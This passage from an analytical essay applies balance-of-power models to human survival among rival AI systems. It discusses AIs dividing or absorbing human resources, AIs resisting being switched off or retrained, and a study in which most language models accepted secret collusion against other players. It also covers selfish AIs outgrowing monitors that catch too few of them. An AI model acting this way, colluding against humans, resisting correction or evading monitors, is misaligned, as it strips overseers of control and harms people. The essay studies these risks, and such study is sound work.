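Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, looked for periods in which exactly three great powers dominated a system. He identified three such periods, one after the break-up of Alexander the Great's empire and two in China, which together lasted 174 years. He counted central wars, meaning intense wars that involve most of the great powers and may threaten their survival.

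| System | Approximate armies, strongest power first | Central wars | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean, 281–202 BC | Egypt 70,000–75,000; Seleucid Empire 60,000–70,000; Macedon 40,000 | 4 | Egypt collapsed from within and the other two attacked it |
| Three Kingdoms, AD 214–264 | Wei 500,000; Wu 230,000; Shu 102,000 | 3 | Wei conquered Shu |
| Northern and Southern Dynasties, AD 535–577 | Eastern Wei 200,000; Liang 100,000; Western Wei 50,000 | 2 | Northern Zhou, the successor of Western Wei, conquered Northern Qi, the successor of Eastern Wei |

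Nine wars in 174 years is one every 19 years. Motin compares this with one every 35 years in systems of two great powers and one every 39 years in systems of more than three. He notes that the Three Kingdoms fought almost without a break, so one could count all their fighting as a single war. That would lower the rate to one every 25 years, which is still more frequent than in the other systems.

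Motin presents this as evidence against Wagner, whom he takes to argue that three-power systems are inherently peaceful. But Wagner's claim about three actors concerned their survival, and Motin says he does not examine stability in that sense. His cases are mixed evidence on survival, since all three powers lasted four to eight decades before the system broke down.

We can roughly check the models against history by treating soldiers as resources. In the eastern Mediterranean, nobody had more than half of the total, so all three powers were essential, and all three survived for nearly eighty years. In both Chinese systems, the strongest power was predominant. Wei had about 60 per cent of the soldiers in the Three Kingdoms, and Eastern Wei had about 57 per cent in the later system. According to the models, each could have absorbed its rivals immediately. But Wei needed decades to defeat Shu,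 and Eastern Wei never absorbed either rival. Eastern Wei's successor fell to what had been the weakest of the three powers.

(The figures are crude. Those for Wu and Shu date from the end of each kingdom, and the figure for Western Wei is from the 550s.)

Geography explains much of this. Mountains protected Shu and Western Wei, and the Yangzi River protected Wu. Wei also had to spread its troops along a long border, and trouble at court kept it from using its full strength for more than thirty years. Western Wei used the time it gained to reform its army, and by 575 its successor had 170,000 troops ready to attack. A weak power behind a good barrier may survive long enough to become a strong one, which the static models cannot represent.

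Motin also found that the two weaker powers usually sided against the strongest. Macedon and the Seleucids were on good terms for most of the period and fought Egypt together at least once. Shu and Wu were allies for about forty years. This is evidence against the threat game, in which the smallest of three countries is just as willing to help the largest as to oppose it. But Wu declared allegiance to Wei in 217 so that it could attack Shu, and Western Wei seized much of Liang when Liang was weakened by civil war.

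The threat game is more accurate about who started the wars. The second-strongest power began seven of the nine and the strongest began two. The weakest began none, which fits the threat game, where the smallest country has nothing to gain from any possible outcome. Motin similarly argues that the weakest power avoids starting wars because the fall of either rival would leave it alone with a much stronger survivor.

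In these cases the weakest power did not defend a rival in trouble, although this reasoning implies that it should have. When Egypt fell into civil war, it sought better relations with its rivals, Macedon and the Seleucids, but in late 203 BC they secretly agreed to divide its territories. Macedon was the weaker of the two and had most to fear from being left alone with the Seleucids. But if Egypt was going to fall anyway, Macedon was better off with a share. Motin found four cases in which the other powers rushed to seize what they could from one that seemed about to collapse. A third power may therefore be safe only while the others believe it can be saved. Egypt survived because it appealed to Rome, a power outside the system, and Rome intervened. Egypt kept its own rulers until Rome annexed it in 30 BC.

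### How states die

Great powers are only a small part of the record. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied what happened to states of all sizes since 1816. She counted a state as dead when it formally lost control of its foreign policy to another state. About a third of the states in her data died, most of them violently. Between 1816 and 1945, one died roughly every three years. Since 1945, violent state death has been very rare.

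Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die. This counts against the idea that a state in the middle is safe because both sides need it. Each rival may prefer the buffer to stay independent, but each also fears that the other will take it first. A buffer can try to play its neighbours off against each other, as C does with A and B in the running example, but this works only if one of them values the buffer's help more than its territory.

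Neighbours can also agree to divide a weak state among themselves. Russia, Prussia and Austria each took part of Poland in 1772. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795 all three divided what was left. Each wanted a portion partly to keep the others from becoming stronger relative to it. Theorem 1 predicts the same outcome for an actor such as D, whose resources the others can divide without endangering one another. The elimination of weak states therefore gives the theory some support.

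It is harder to explain why so many other states survived. Luxembourg could not have tipped the balance among the great powers in 1870 and cannot now. The same is true of most members of the United Nations.

### Why weak states survive

Fazal attributes the decline in violent state death after 1945 to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted. Governments still invaded other countries, but they were more likely to replace the rulers than to annex the land. When Iraq did annex Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition forced it out within seven months. The timing of the decline fits her explanation, but it also fits others, since nuclear weapons and American military dominance arrived in the same decade. Oil also gave the coalition another reason to rescue Kuwait. A system in which a very strong state enforces the norm differs somewhat from the anarchy that the models describe.

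Norms can also work by changing what people will accept. Kaufman and colleagues cite Robert Jackson's argument that the principle of national self-determination helped break up the European colonial empires. As a result, dozens of weak states came into being after 1945, more than a theory based only on resources would predict.

Trade alone is a less convincing explanation. Before 1914, the powers with the closest economic ties generally settled their crises without war, and the fighting that year began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, whose ties to the other powers were weaker. But within a week Germany had invaded Belgium, one of the most open economies in Europe, because a route to France was then worth more to Germany than Belgian trade.

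Conquest may also use up more resources than it brings in. Kaufman and colleagues report that scholars disagree about whether it is still profitable. They add that the answer varied in ancient times too, because some empires were better than others at turning captured land into new strength. The expense of occupation might well deter an attack on Vietnam, but it cannot be what protects the smallest states, since Germany overran Luxembourg in a day in 1940 and annexed it two years later.

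A weak state can depend on a stronger patron, as Luxembourg did when Allied armies restored its independence. Patrons sometimes act for reasons unrelated to the weak state's strength, such as its harbour, a mountain pass or a common enemy. In the running example, D would need two such patrons among the three stronger actors. The protection lasts as long as the patron remains interested and strong. Weak states seem to understand this, since Kaufman and colleagues expect the weakest to hide from a rising power or side with it, because they could add almost nothing to a coalition against it.

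If the models describe only great powers, as a defender could argue, they can't predict whether weak states survive. That scope is reasonable, and it would explain why the tests on Europe left out Belgium and Denmark. But if small states are just resources for great powers to collect, the models don't explain why European governments took most of Africa between 1871 and 1914 and left Belgium, Denmark and Switzerland alone, even though these were closer and richer. A plausible explanation is that taking a small European state might have brought another great power into the war, as the invasion of Belgium brought in Britain, while the powers could usually bargain over African territory. This explanation depends on what the great powers cared about as well as on what they held.

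The opposite reply is to count every state as an actor, but then, strangely, adding small states can protect D even though its own holdings and those of its three strong rivals stay the same. Suppose four small states with 5 units each join the running example of (81, 80, 60, 40). The total is now 281, so a majority needs more than 140.5. B and C together have 140, which is no longer enough, but any one of the small states can give them a majority. A, D and all four small states together have 141, and would lose their majority if any one of them left. All eight actors are therefore essential, and by Theorem 1 all eight are safe.

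The effect grows with the number of states. In a world of nearly two hundred states of every size, none holding half of all power, the states other than any given one can almost always divide into two nearly equal camps. In theory, even Luxembourg can tip some coalition, but that coalition might need a hundred governments whose combined strength matched that of the other hundred to within a tiny fraction of one per cent. Nobody can measure power that precisely, so the possibility would not deter an attacker. Theorem 1 does not explain why small states survive if only great powers count, and if all states count, it implies that nearly all of them are safe, including many that their neighbours later destroyed.

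## Whether humans would survive among rival AI systems

With nearly two hundred states, almost every one can, at least in theory, turn some losing coalition into a winning one. If three or four AI systems held most of the world's power, it would be harder for an actor to do this, and a few units of power could determine whether it can.

Humans can be modelled as one actor with power h among AI systems that choose their own allies. Power here means whatever decides a fight, such as computing hardware, energy, factories and weapons. Niou and Ordeshook wrote about states, and Acemoglu and colleagues about juntas, so applying their models to humans and AIs is an inference. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) mentions that humans might play AI systems against each other as a "balance of power" strategy. But it analyses only one AI facing a unified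 human authority, and notes that the more complex case is difficult to formalise.

### The gap that humans would have to fill

Humans, like any other actor, are essential if and only if the others can split into two camps whose difference in power is less than h. Humans can then make the weaker camp win by joining it. (A difference of exactly h also counts.)

Only the most even split matters, so a few sums are enough.

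| Power of the AIs | Most even split | Difference | Humans are essential with |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 90, 80) | 90 and 80 against 100 | 70 | More than 70 |
| (100, 90, 80, 70) | 100 and 70 against 90 and 80 | 0 | Any positive amount |
| (100, 90, 80, 75) | 100 and 75 against 90 and 80 | 5 | More than 5 |

Among the three AIs, humans need more than a fifth of all the power in the system to survive. Adding a fourth AI with 70 units removes that requirement, because the AIs can now divide into two equally powerful sides and humans could break the tie with a single unit. This holds even though humans have no more power than before and a smaller share of the total.

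If the fourth AI grows to 75, humans become inessential even though they still have 3 units. If it grows to 90, they become essential again, because 100 and 80 together now equal 90 and 90. Between 70 and 110, humans are essential when the fourth AI is near 70, 90 or 110, and inessential otherwise.

Equal growth among the AIs is bad for humans who do not keep up. If all four AIs double from (100, 90, 80, 75) while humans stay at 7 units, the smallest difference doubles from 5 to 10, and humans lose their protection.

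### Why more rivals leave smaller gaps

Mathematicians call the search for the most even split the number partitioning problem. *The Easiest Hard Problem* (Mertens, 2003) reviews the case of random numbers. Each extra number doubles the count of possible splits, but the typical difference between the two sides grows only in proportion to the square root of how many numbers there are, because large and small numbers on opposite sides partly cancel out. The number of splits therefore grows much faster than the range of their typical differences, and some splits come very close to even.

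For N rivals, Mertens' formulas give an average smallest gap of about

√(2πN⟨a²⟩) / 2^N,

where ⟨a²⟩ is the average of the rivals' squared powers. The next table applies this to rivals whose powers are random numbers between 0 and 100. The formula is meant for large N, so the first row is rough.

| Rivals | Possible splits | Average smallest gap | Share of the rivals' total power |
|---|---|---|---|
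| 5 | 16 | 10 units | 4% |
| 10 | 512 | 0.45 units | 0.09% |
| 20 | 524,288 | 0.0006 units | 0.00006% |

By this estimate, humans with 1 per cent of the power among ten rivals would almost certainly be essential. But power among rival AIs may not be distributed like random numbers. If one AI has more power than everyone else combined, humans won't be essential, however many small rivals there are. Near-equality can be almost as bad for humans. Five AIs with 100 units each can split no more evenly than 300 against 200, so humans would need as much power as one of the AIs to be essential. Six such AIs can split 300 against 300, so any positive amount would be enough.

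Even a very small gap protects humans poorly if nobody knows about it. In (100, 90, 80, 70), humans with 1 unit are essential, but an AI that overestimates the fourth rival's power by 2 units will conclude that humans are not. The AIs must know one another's power to within roughly h to see that anyone needs humans, and they have reasons to conceal their power.

Having more rivals would give humans more possible partners without making those partners more dependable. Ten rivals can divide into two sides in 512 ways. If their power is set at random, the sides differ by less than 5 units in about eleven of these splits, and humans with 5 units could tip any of them. If each rival's power then rose or fell by about 5 per cent, humans would typically lose the ability to tip more than half of those splits but gain the ability to tip others. Humans would probably remain essential, but they would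 have to keep finding a different set of partners.

Finding the best split is also computationally hard. *Strong Low Degree Hardness for the Number Partitioning Problem* (2025) notes that deciding whether a perfect split exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Simple shortcuts can miss the best split. If five AIs have powers of 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40, assigning each in turn to the weaker camp, strongest first, gives 170 against 130, so humans would seem to need 40 units. But 80 and 70 together exactly match the other three. A computer can check all 16 splits instantly, and twenty rivals would be hardly any harder. For any plausible number of major AI powers, the hard part would be measuring their power.

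### What each view implies for humans

Under Theorem 1, humans are safe above the threshold and in danger below it. But an actor is safe in this model as long as it keeps something. Suppose the AIs have (100, 90, 80) and humans have 72, just enough to be essential. If two AIs threaten them, humans can save themselves by giving the largest AI 71 units, which brings it to exactly half of the total of 342 and freezes the system at (171, 90, 80, 1). Humans survive with one seventy-second of what they had. If the original 72 units had supported eight billion people, the remaining unit would support about 110 million.

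Horowitz's argument is more favourable to humans, since those who are essential keep everything. Under his weaker assumption, even inessential humans keep everything, provided that other AIs would turn on any attacker. But the conditions under which his argument fails include fast offensive technology and unequal growth, which are serious problems here. An AI that could seize human resources within hours could do so before its rivals organised against it.

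The theory of self-enforcing coalitions gives quite different thresholds. The table applies under majority rule, when elimination is permanent and humans are weaker than the strongest AI.

| Power of the AIs | Humans are safe under Theorem 1 with | Humans survive in a self-enforcing coalition with |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 90, 80) | More than 70 | More than 10 |
| (100, 90, 80, 70) | Any positive amount | Between 10 and 90 |
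| (100, 90, 80, 75) | More than 5 | Between 10 and 90 |

If three AIs have power 100, 90 and 80 and humans have 15, the two weaker AIs eliminate the strongest but keep humans alive, because without humans the AI with 90 could then destroy the one with 80. If four AIs have power 100, 90, 80 and 70 and humans have 5, humans die, although Theorem 1 implies that they are safe. The AIs with 90, 80 and 70 can trust one another after removing everyone else, and humans are too weak to make any smaller group trustworthy.

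If nobody forms alliances and the stronger side nearly always wins, humans, as the weakest actor, almost certainly disappear. If AIs attack only their enemies, humans can survive without any power as long as no AI wants them gone. When threats come one after another, humans may be unable to make offers that any AI believes, even if they are essential.

These answers also depend on humans acting together. With AIs at (100, 90, 80), two groups of humans with 36 units each can still change the result, but only if both join the strongest AI, which gives that side 172 of the 342 units. If one group joins the strongest AI and the other joins its rivals, the rivals keep their majority.

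### Whether copies of one AI are one actor

AIs are harder to count than states. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to repair an internet connection and brings in models from several other companies to help. When the group breaks the law, it isn't clear whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

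The proposed solution is a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, that can hold property and answer for its actions in court. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, so those in charge of such a company would share control only with AIs they were sure had the same goals. Companies that chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Over time, each surviving company would behave like a single agent with fairly consistent aims.

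An actor is defined here as something that chooses its own allies, so a thousand copies of an AI model that share goals and resources count as one actor, but two copies that control separate resources for different ends count as two.

Whether humans are safe can depend on the number of actors. Suppose that two of the AIs in the (100, 90, 80, 70) example turn out to be one actor.

| AIs that act as one | Resulting powers | Humans then need |
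|---|---|---|
| 100 and 70 | (170, 90, 80) | Any positive amount |
| 100 and 80 | (180, 90, 70) | More than 20 |
| 80 and 70 | (150, 100, 90) | More than 40 |
| 100 and 90 | (190, 80, 70) | More than 40 |

In the last case, humans with less than 40 units face an actor that can absorb everyone. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a future in which one AI controls everything with one in which many coexist in a more or less stable equilibrium. If most of the world's AIs were copies that acted together, what looked like many coexisting AIs could really be one AI in control of everything.

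Even copies with different owners might not behave as rivals. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. When the models were told nothing about similarity, all except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar the other player was to it. Six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at high similarity, in most cases once similarity reached 60 to 80 per cent.

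The players' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest rather than kindness. Most appealed to their own payoff and treated their own choice as evidence of what a similar player would choose. If two players are bound to make the same choice, each gets a higher payoff by cooperating than by defecting. Humans could hardly benefit from this reasoning, since they would be the actor least similar to the others.

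But the effect was far from universal. GPT-5.4 mini defected however similar the other player was. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, and not at all when told that the other player was identical. Cooperation also fell when there were more than two players. Kundu and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain this drop. If each pair of n players has similarity b, the players may fall short of the best common outcome by up to a fraction 1 − b^(n−1) of the range of possible payoffs. At 95 per cent similarity, the maximum shortfall is 5 per cent for two players and 37 per cent for ten.

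*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested whether copies of a language model could coordinate without communicating when each knew only that the others were copies of it. Pairs often did better than standard game theory predicts, but teams were much less reliable. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models from seven providers. Anthropic's models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 69 to 72 per cent of the time, and Google's 8 to 57 per cent.

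These are small games with low stakes, and the models could not discuss their plans at length. The results give some reason to expect copies of the same model to cooperate more easily than different models, but not to expect all AIs to form a single bloc.

### If AIs could bind themselves

An alliance among AIs would be more dangerous to humans if its members could make promises they could not break, because they would no longer fear becoming the alliance's next target. Wagner reached the same conclusion about states.

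If three AIs have power of 100, 90 and 80 and humans have 15, the two weaker AIs spare humans only because the AI with 80 needs protection from the AI with 90. If the AI with 90 could bind itself never to attack its partner, the two would no longer need humans.

Software might make such promises easier for AIs than they are for governments. Two AIs could let each other inspect their code, or hand the captured resources to a program they had written together. But each would have to be sure that its partner was running the code it had shown, and that the partner could not find a way around the agreement later. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) raises this problem for agreements between humans and AI, because the AI may later be able to outthink whatever enforces its promise. An AI would face the same problem with a rival that was improving quickly.

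The same ability could help humans who had something to offer. With AIs at (100, 90, 80) and humans at 75, humans and the strongest AI can together defeat the other two. But if the strongest AI gained more than 72.5 units, it would hold over half of the total and could absorb humans as well. Humans would be much safer in that alliance if the AI could bind itself to stop. Mohseni argues that humans should secure such commitments early, while they can still halt the development of AI that does not need humans. Their bargaining position would be weaker later.

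AIs may not need binding agreements to start conspiring. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models a secret alliance with one other player in two four-player games, one about bluffing and the other about sharing a renewable resource. The offer was either a private communication channel or secret strategic hints. They told the models that this was unfair to the other players. Ten of the models accepted at least 98 per cent of the time, often admitting the unfairness in their explanations.

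Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every such offer. When the researchers described the same tools neutrally, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints about half the time. Qwen accepted both more often than not. The responses of four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, depended on wording in the same way.

An alliance formed only if the chosen partner also agreed. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but chose Claude as its partner 97 per cent of the time, so only 3 per cent of those alliances began. In the games themselves, which used four smaller models, working alliances produced lasting gaps in score between members and outsiders. The study shows that many AIs will readily join a coalition against whoever is left out, but it does not show that they prefer one another to humans, because all the players were AIs.

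### What humans could offer

Models of conquest don't fit relations between AIs and humans if AIs gain more by trading with humans than by robbing them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) makes the most optimistic case, and he doesn't assume that AIs care about humans or that human governments can punish AIs.

In his model, several superintelligent AIs each control a territory. A local AI can take everything that humans produce, but they will then move what they can to a rival's territory. It can also "skim", taking little enough that they stay. Suppose that taking everything yields 100 units now and 10 in every later period, while skimming yields 40 in every period. Skimming is better if the AI values the next period at two thirds or more of the present one, since

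(100 − 40) / (100 − 10) = 2/3.

Competition among AIs therefore protects humans, because every AI would benefit from more taxpayers and humans can choose which AI to pay taxes to. This protection does not depend on humans being able to tip a coalition.

If the AIs colluded or one became dominant, humans could no longer leave. Thompson argues that a patient AI would still tax them moderately, because it would suffer from any fall in their output. Even an AI with only one chance to rob them might pay in advance, since it cannot steal what humans have not yet produced. He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans have no credible sanctions and no exit, and the AI they face cares little about the future.

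That conclusion depends on human output being worth more to the AI than the resources humans use. Suppose the AI in the example could run the mines and farms itself once humans were gone, and get 50 units in every later period. Taking everything would then give it more than skimming in every period, and patience would strengthen the case for doing so. Patience could also endanger humans by making the AIs fight one another for everything, as in Krainin and Wiseman's model of countries.

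*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) explains why human work might keep its value even if AIs did everything better. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour gives up $500 if she spends half an hour doing her own taxes. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even if the accountant takes longer. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI that wanted to discover prime numbers might likewise hire humans to look after its computers, so that it could use all its computing power to find primes.

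Salib and Goldstein accept that this works only if the AIs' scarcest resource is something humans do not use. If AIs are short of computer chips, they can pay humans in food and energy. If they are short of energy, every human uses some of what the AIs need most, so the AIs have an incentive to take over power production and let humans starve. Salib and Goldstein add that a more capable AI might remove the shortage, for example by building fusion reactors.

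Mohseni replies that human work having some value is not enough, because that value has to cover what humans need. He asks when an AI that doesn't care about humans would leave them as well off as they were before AI. Let x be the share of resources that humans need for this, and θ the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without them. Let γ be the cost that humans could impose on it if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its potential output. The AI will agree to leave them enough only if

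x < (1 − θ) + γ.

For example, suppose humans need 10 per cent of all resources, and the AI can produce 95 per cent of its output without them. Their cooperation is worth at most 5 per cent of its output, so they must also be able to inflict losses of more than 5 per cent in a conflict. Their cooperation loses value as the AI becomes more independent, and the same act of sabotage reduces its output by a smaller fraction as it becomes more productive.

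Rival AIs may bid against one another for human help, but Mohseni finds that they will not bid above 1 − θ, or 5 per cent in the example. Humans may get less than that if they compete with one another. When several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, it can play them off against one another until each group gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. To hold out for more, humans would need joint control of a supply such as chips or electricity, and most people would then depend on whoever controlled it.

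*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares AI more closely to an invasive species than to a predator, because companies design AI to do the work that humans do. A predator would starve without its prey, so the two can coexist even when they are very unequal.

An AI that doesn't need humans might have no reason to attack them. Mohseni agrees that humans would lose nothing if AIs could get what they wanted without touching human property. In the basic balance-of-power model, the strong rob the weak because they lose nothing by doing so. If attackers suffer real losses from fighting, a small enough prize is not worth taking, which may be partly why many weak states have survived. But humans now occupy the Earth's best land and control its power supply, so they would start with a lot worth taking. Competition would also make it harder for AIs to leave those resources alone,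 since a rival might take them first.

### Whether law would hold

All the balance-of-power models assume anarchy, but courts, police forces and governments already constrain the companies that own AI systems. Salib and Goldstein want to extend this legal order to AIs by letting them make contracts, hold property and sue.

They describe the present situation as a prisoner's dilemma. A company has a strong reason to switch off or retrain an AI with the wrong goals, so the AI has a strong reason to resist, and each side does best by striking first. A peace treaty would not help, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, the destroyed side could not sue. But courts can enforce small contracts, and a long series of profitable trades would give both sides more than a war could.

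War would also be destructive. In one of their examples, humans and AIs have equal chances of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the original total from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each more than that. The example has only two sides, however, and Gallop found that three sides can go to war even when such bargains exist.

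Salib and Goldstein also answer the objection that law is irrelevant when the parties are strong enough to ignore it. Under their proposal, peaceful trade and mutual attack would both be equilibria, and each side would want to do what it expected the other to do. Law could then matter by making peace the obvious thing to expect, even if it could not force anyone to comply. They think an AI would do better by attacking only if it were so powerful that it could win while losing almost nothing, or faced no real limits on what it could do by itself, or both.

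They would not give AIs every right. For example, they would deny AIs the right to reproduce, because an AI that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer have an incentive to keep the peace. The legal argument, like the balance of power, therefore depends on the number of independent actors.

If humans lost their power, a law protecting them would need someone else to enforce it. Mohseni points out that the enforcer would be either another AI, whose attitude to humans would matter, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. He also discusses the economist Robin Hanson's hope that humans could live on income from their property under a law that all parties accept. AIs would have their own reasons to want such a law, since weaker AIs would also fear confiscation. But they could protect one another's property and leave humans out, just as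 every member of a security pact could gain by robbing a newcomer whom none of them needed.

### Losing power without a fight

Humans could also fall below the threshold without anyone threatening them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they depend on people. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI did most of the work, companies would need fewer workers, and workers would have less to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

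Humans can lose power even if no AI seeks it. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that does not, and the firms that gain can use their wealth to influence politics. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from an absolute one, in which AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities.

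In the balance-of-power models, an actor keeps its resources until another takes them or it gives them up to save itself. Among AI rivals, humans give up theirs through thousands of ordinary business decisions, each sensible to whoever makes it. A relative decline would be enough to end humans' protection, as when the AIs at (100, 90, 80, 75) doubled their resources and humans stayed at 7 units. Humans might also stop being an actor if AIs made the decisions in the governments and companies meant to represent people.

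*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. The assumption matters because mass unemployment or a political revolt could interrupt the process while people still had votes and governments still had armies. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues, however, that the same pressures would weaken people's ability to organise, because AI could influence culture and politics as well as work. Neither side can yet cite a society that has gone through the whole process.

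### If some AIs care about humans

An AI that valued humans for their own sake would do more for their survival than any small increase in their own power. Suppose that three AIs have 100, 90 and 80 units of power, humans have one, and the weakest AI would never abandon them. It and the humans would act as a single actor with 81 units. Any two of the three actors could then defeat the third, so humans would be essential through their ally, whereas alone they would have needed more than 70 units. One friendly AI would be enough, provided that it was itself essential.

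Mohseni is doubtful that this would last. In his model, an AI gives weight α to human welfare and the rest to its own goal, so α = 1 means perfect alignment. Once an AI has no need of humans and nothing to fear from them, the weight it must give them to leave them as well off as before is at least

κx / (κx + b),

where κ is how much the AI can achieve with each unit of resources and b is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in his units. If humans need a tenth of all resources, the required weight is about 0.14 when κ is 1, 0.61 when κ is 10 and 0.94 when κ is 100. The exact values depend on how one measures the two kinds of benefit, but the requirement rises because a more capable AI gives up more by leaving resources to humans.

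This result assumes that the AI always has a use for more resources. If its goal could be satisfied, or if technology reduced what humans needed as quickly as it increased what AIs could achieve, moderate concern for humans might be enough for them to survive. Mohseni accepts both points, though he doubts that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy indefinitely.

Competition creates a further difficulty because AIs that care about humans give up resources to them. In one model of selection, AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, so selfish AIs, which give humans nothing, grow faster unless monitors penalize them. Suppose caring AIs give humans 10 per cent of their resources. If monitors catch 30 per cent of selfish AIs and take half of their resources, a selfish AI can expect to lose 15 per cent, which is more than a caring AI gives up. If monitors catch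 only 15 per cent, the expected loss falls to 7.5 per cent, and selfish AIs spread.

If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as selfish AIs become more common. When the detection rate starts at 30 per cent, caring AIs can recover as long as fewer than a third of the population is selfish. Above that share, selfish AIs take over.

The loyal ally in (100, 90, 80) would be under the same pressure. If it gave up a tenth of its resources in each round of growth and its rivals gave up nothing, then after seven rounds it would have less than half the power it would otherwise have had, or about 38 units, leaving aside the growth that all three AIs shared. Those 38 units and the second AI's 90 would still easily exceed the strongest AI's 100, so the ally, and humans through it, would remain essential. After about twenty rounds, the ally would be too weak to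 help the second AI hold off the strongest, unless humans had used what it gave them to make up the difference.
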